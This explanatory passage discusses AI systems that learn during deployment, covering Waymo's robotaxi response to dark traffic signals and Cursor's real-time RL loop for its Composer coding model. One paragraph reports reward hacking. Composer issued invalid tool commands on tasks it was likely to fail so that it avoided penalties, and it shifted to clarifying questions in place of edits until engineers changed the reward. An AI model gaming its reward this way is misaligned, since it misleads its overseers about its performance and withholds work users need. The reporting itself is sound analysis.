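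By Waymo's account, the main failure was in the support arrangements, not in the rule for dark signals. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company published the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but not the number of requests, the length of the delays or how many cars got stuck. There was also no comparison fleet with a different design, and human drivers faced gridlock too. Waymo did not say whether the four-way-stop behavior came from RL, imitation or a written rule, so the incident is poor evidence for or against any training method.

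The company responded by starting to send all its cars an update with information about regional power outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also set out to revise its confirmation procedure and emergency plans. In effect, the engineers added a missing observation, much as a display of current travel times helps a frozen policy choose between two roads. The published account describes how engineers updated the cars after the event and does not mention the cars learning during it.

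### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab, keeps learning from live use. In March 2026, the company described a similar process for Composer, its model for writing and editing software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that most training for such models takes place in simulated coding environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate but a user is not, so Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users.

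One update takes about five hours:

1. The current version works with users and generates billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become worse in unexpected ways.
5. If the results are good, it replaces the old version.

This meets Vela and colleagues' three requirements for retraining: feedback usually arrives within an hour, the process is largely automatic, and an update can follow every cycle without waiting for a signal. The short cycle also keeps the data nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

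Unlike the highway trial and the robotaxi incident, Cursor's test of Composer 1.5 had a control group. It was an A/B test, which randomly gave users different versions of the model. With the improved version, 2.28 percent more of the model's edits remained in users' code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and response times by 10.3 percent. The company did not publish sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of live data from that of extra training, because neither group used a version trained for equally long in simulation. It measured general improvement, not recovery after a sudden change in what users want.

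Learning during deployment gave Cursor's model, Composer, new ways to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

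Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulator, because people complain when the model doesn't do its job. Relying on complaints works for software, where a user can reject a bad edit before it does much harm. In traffic, the first sign of a bad action may be a collision, and trying out risky actions is much more dangerous. A five-hour cycle would also be too slow for a car at its first dark traffic signal, because the car has to act within seconds using the parameters it already has.
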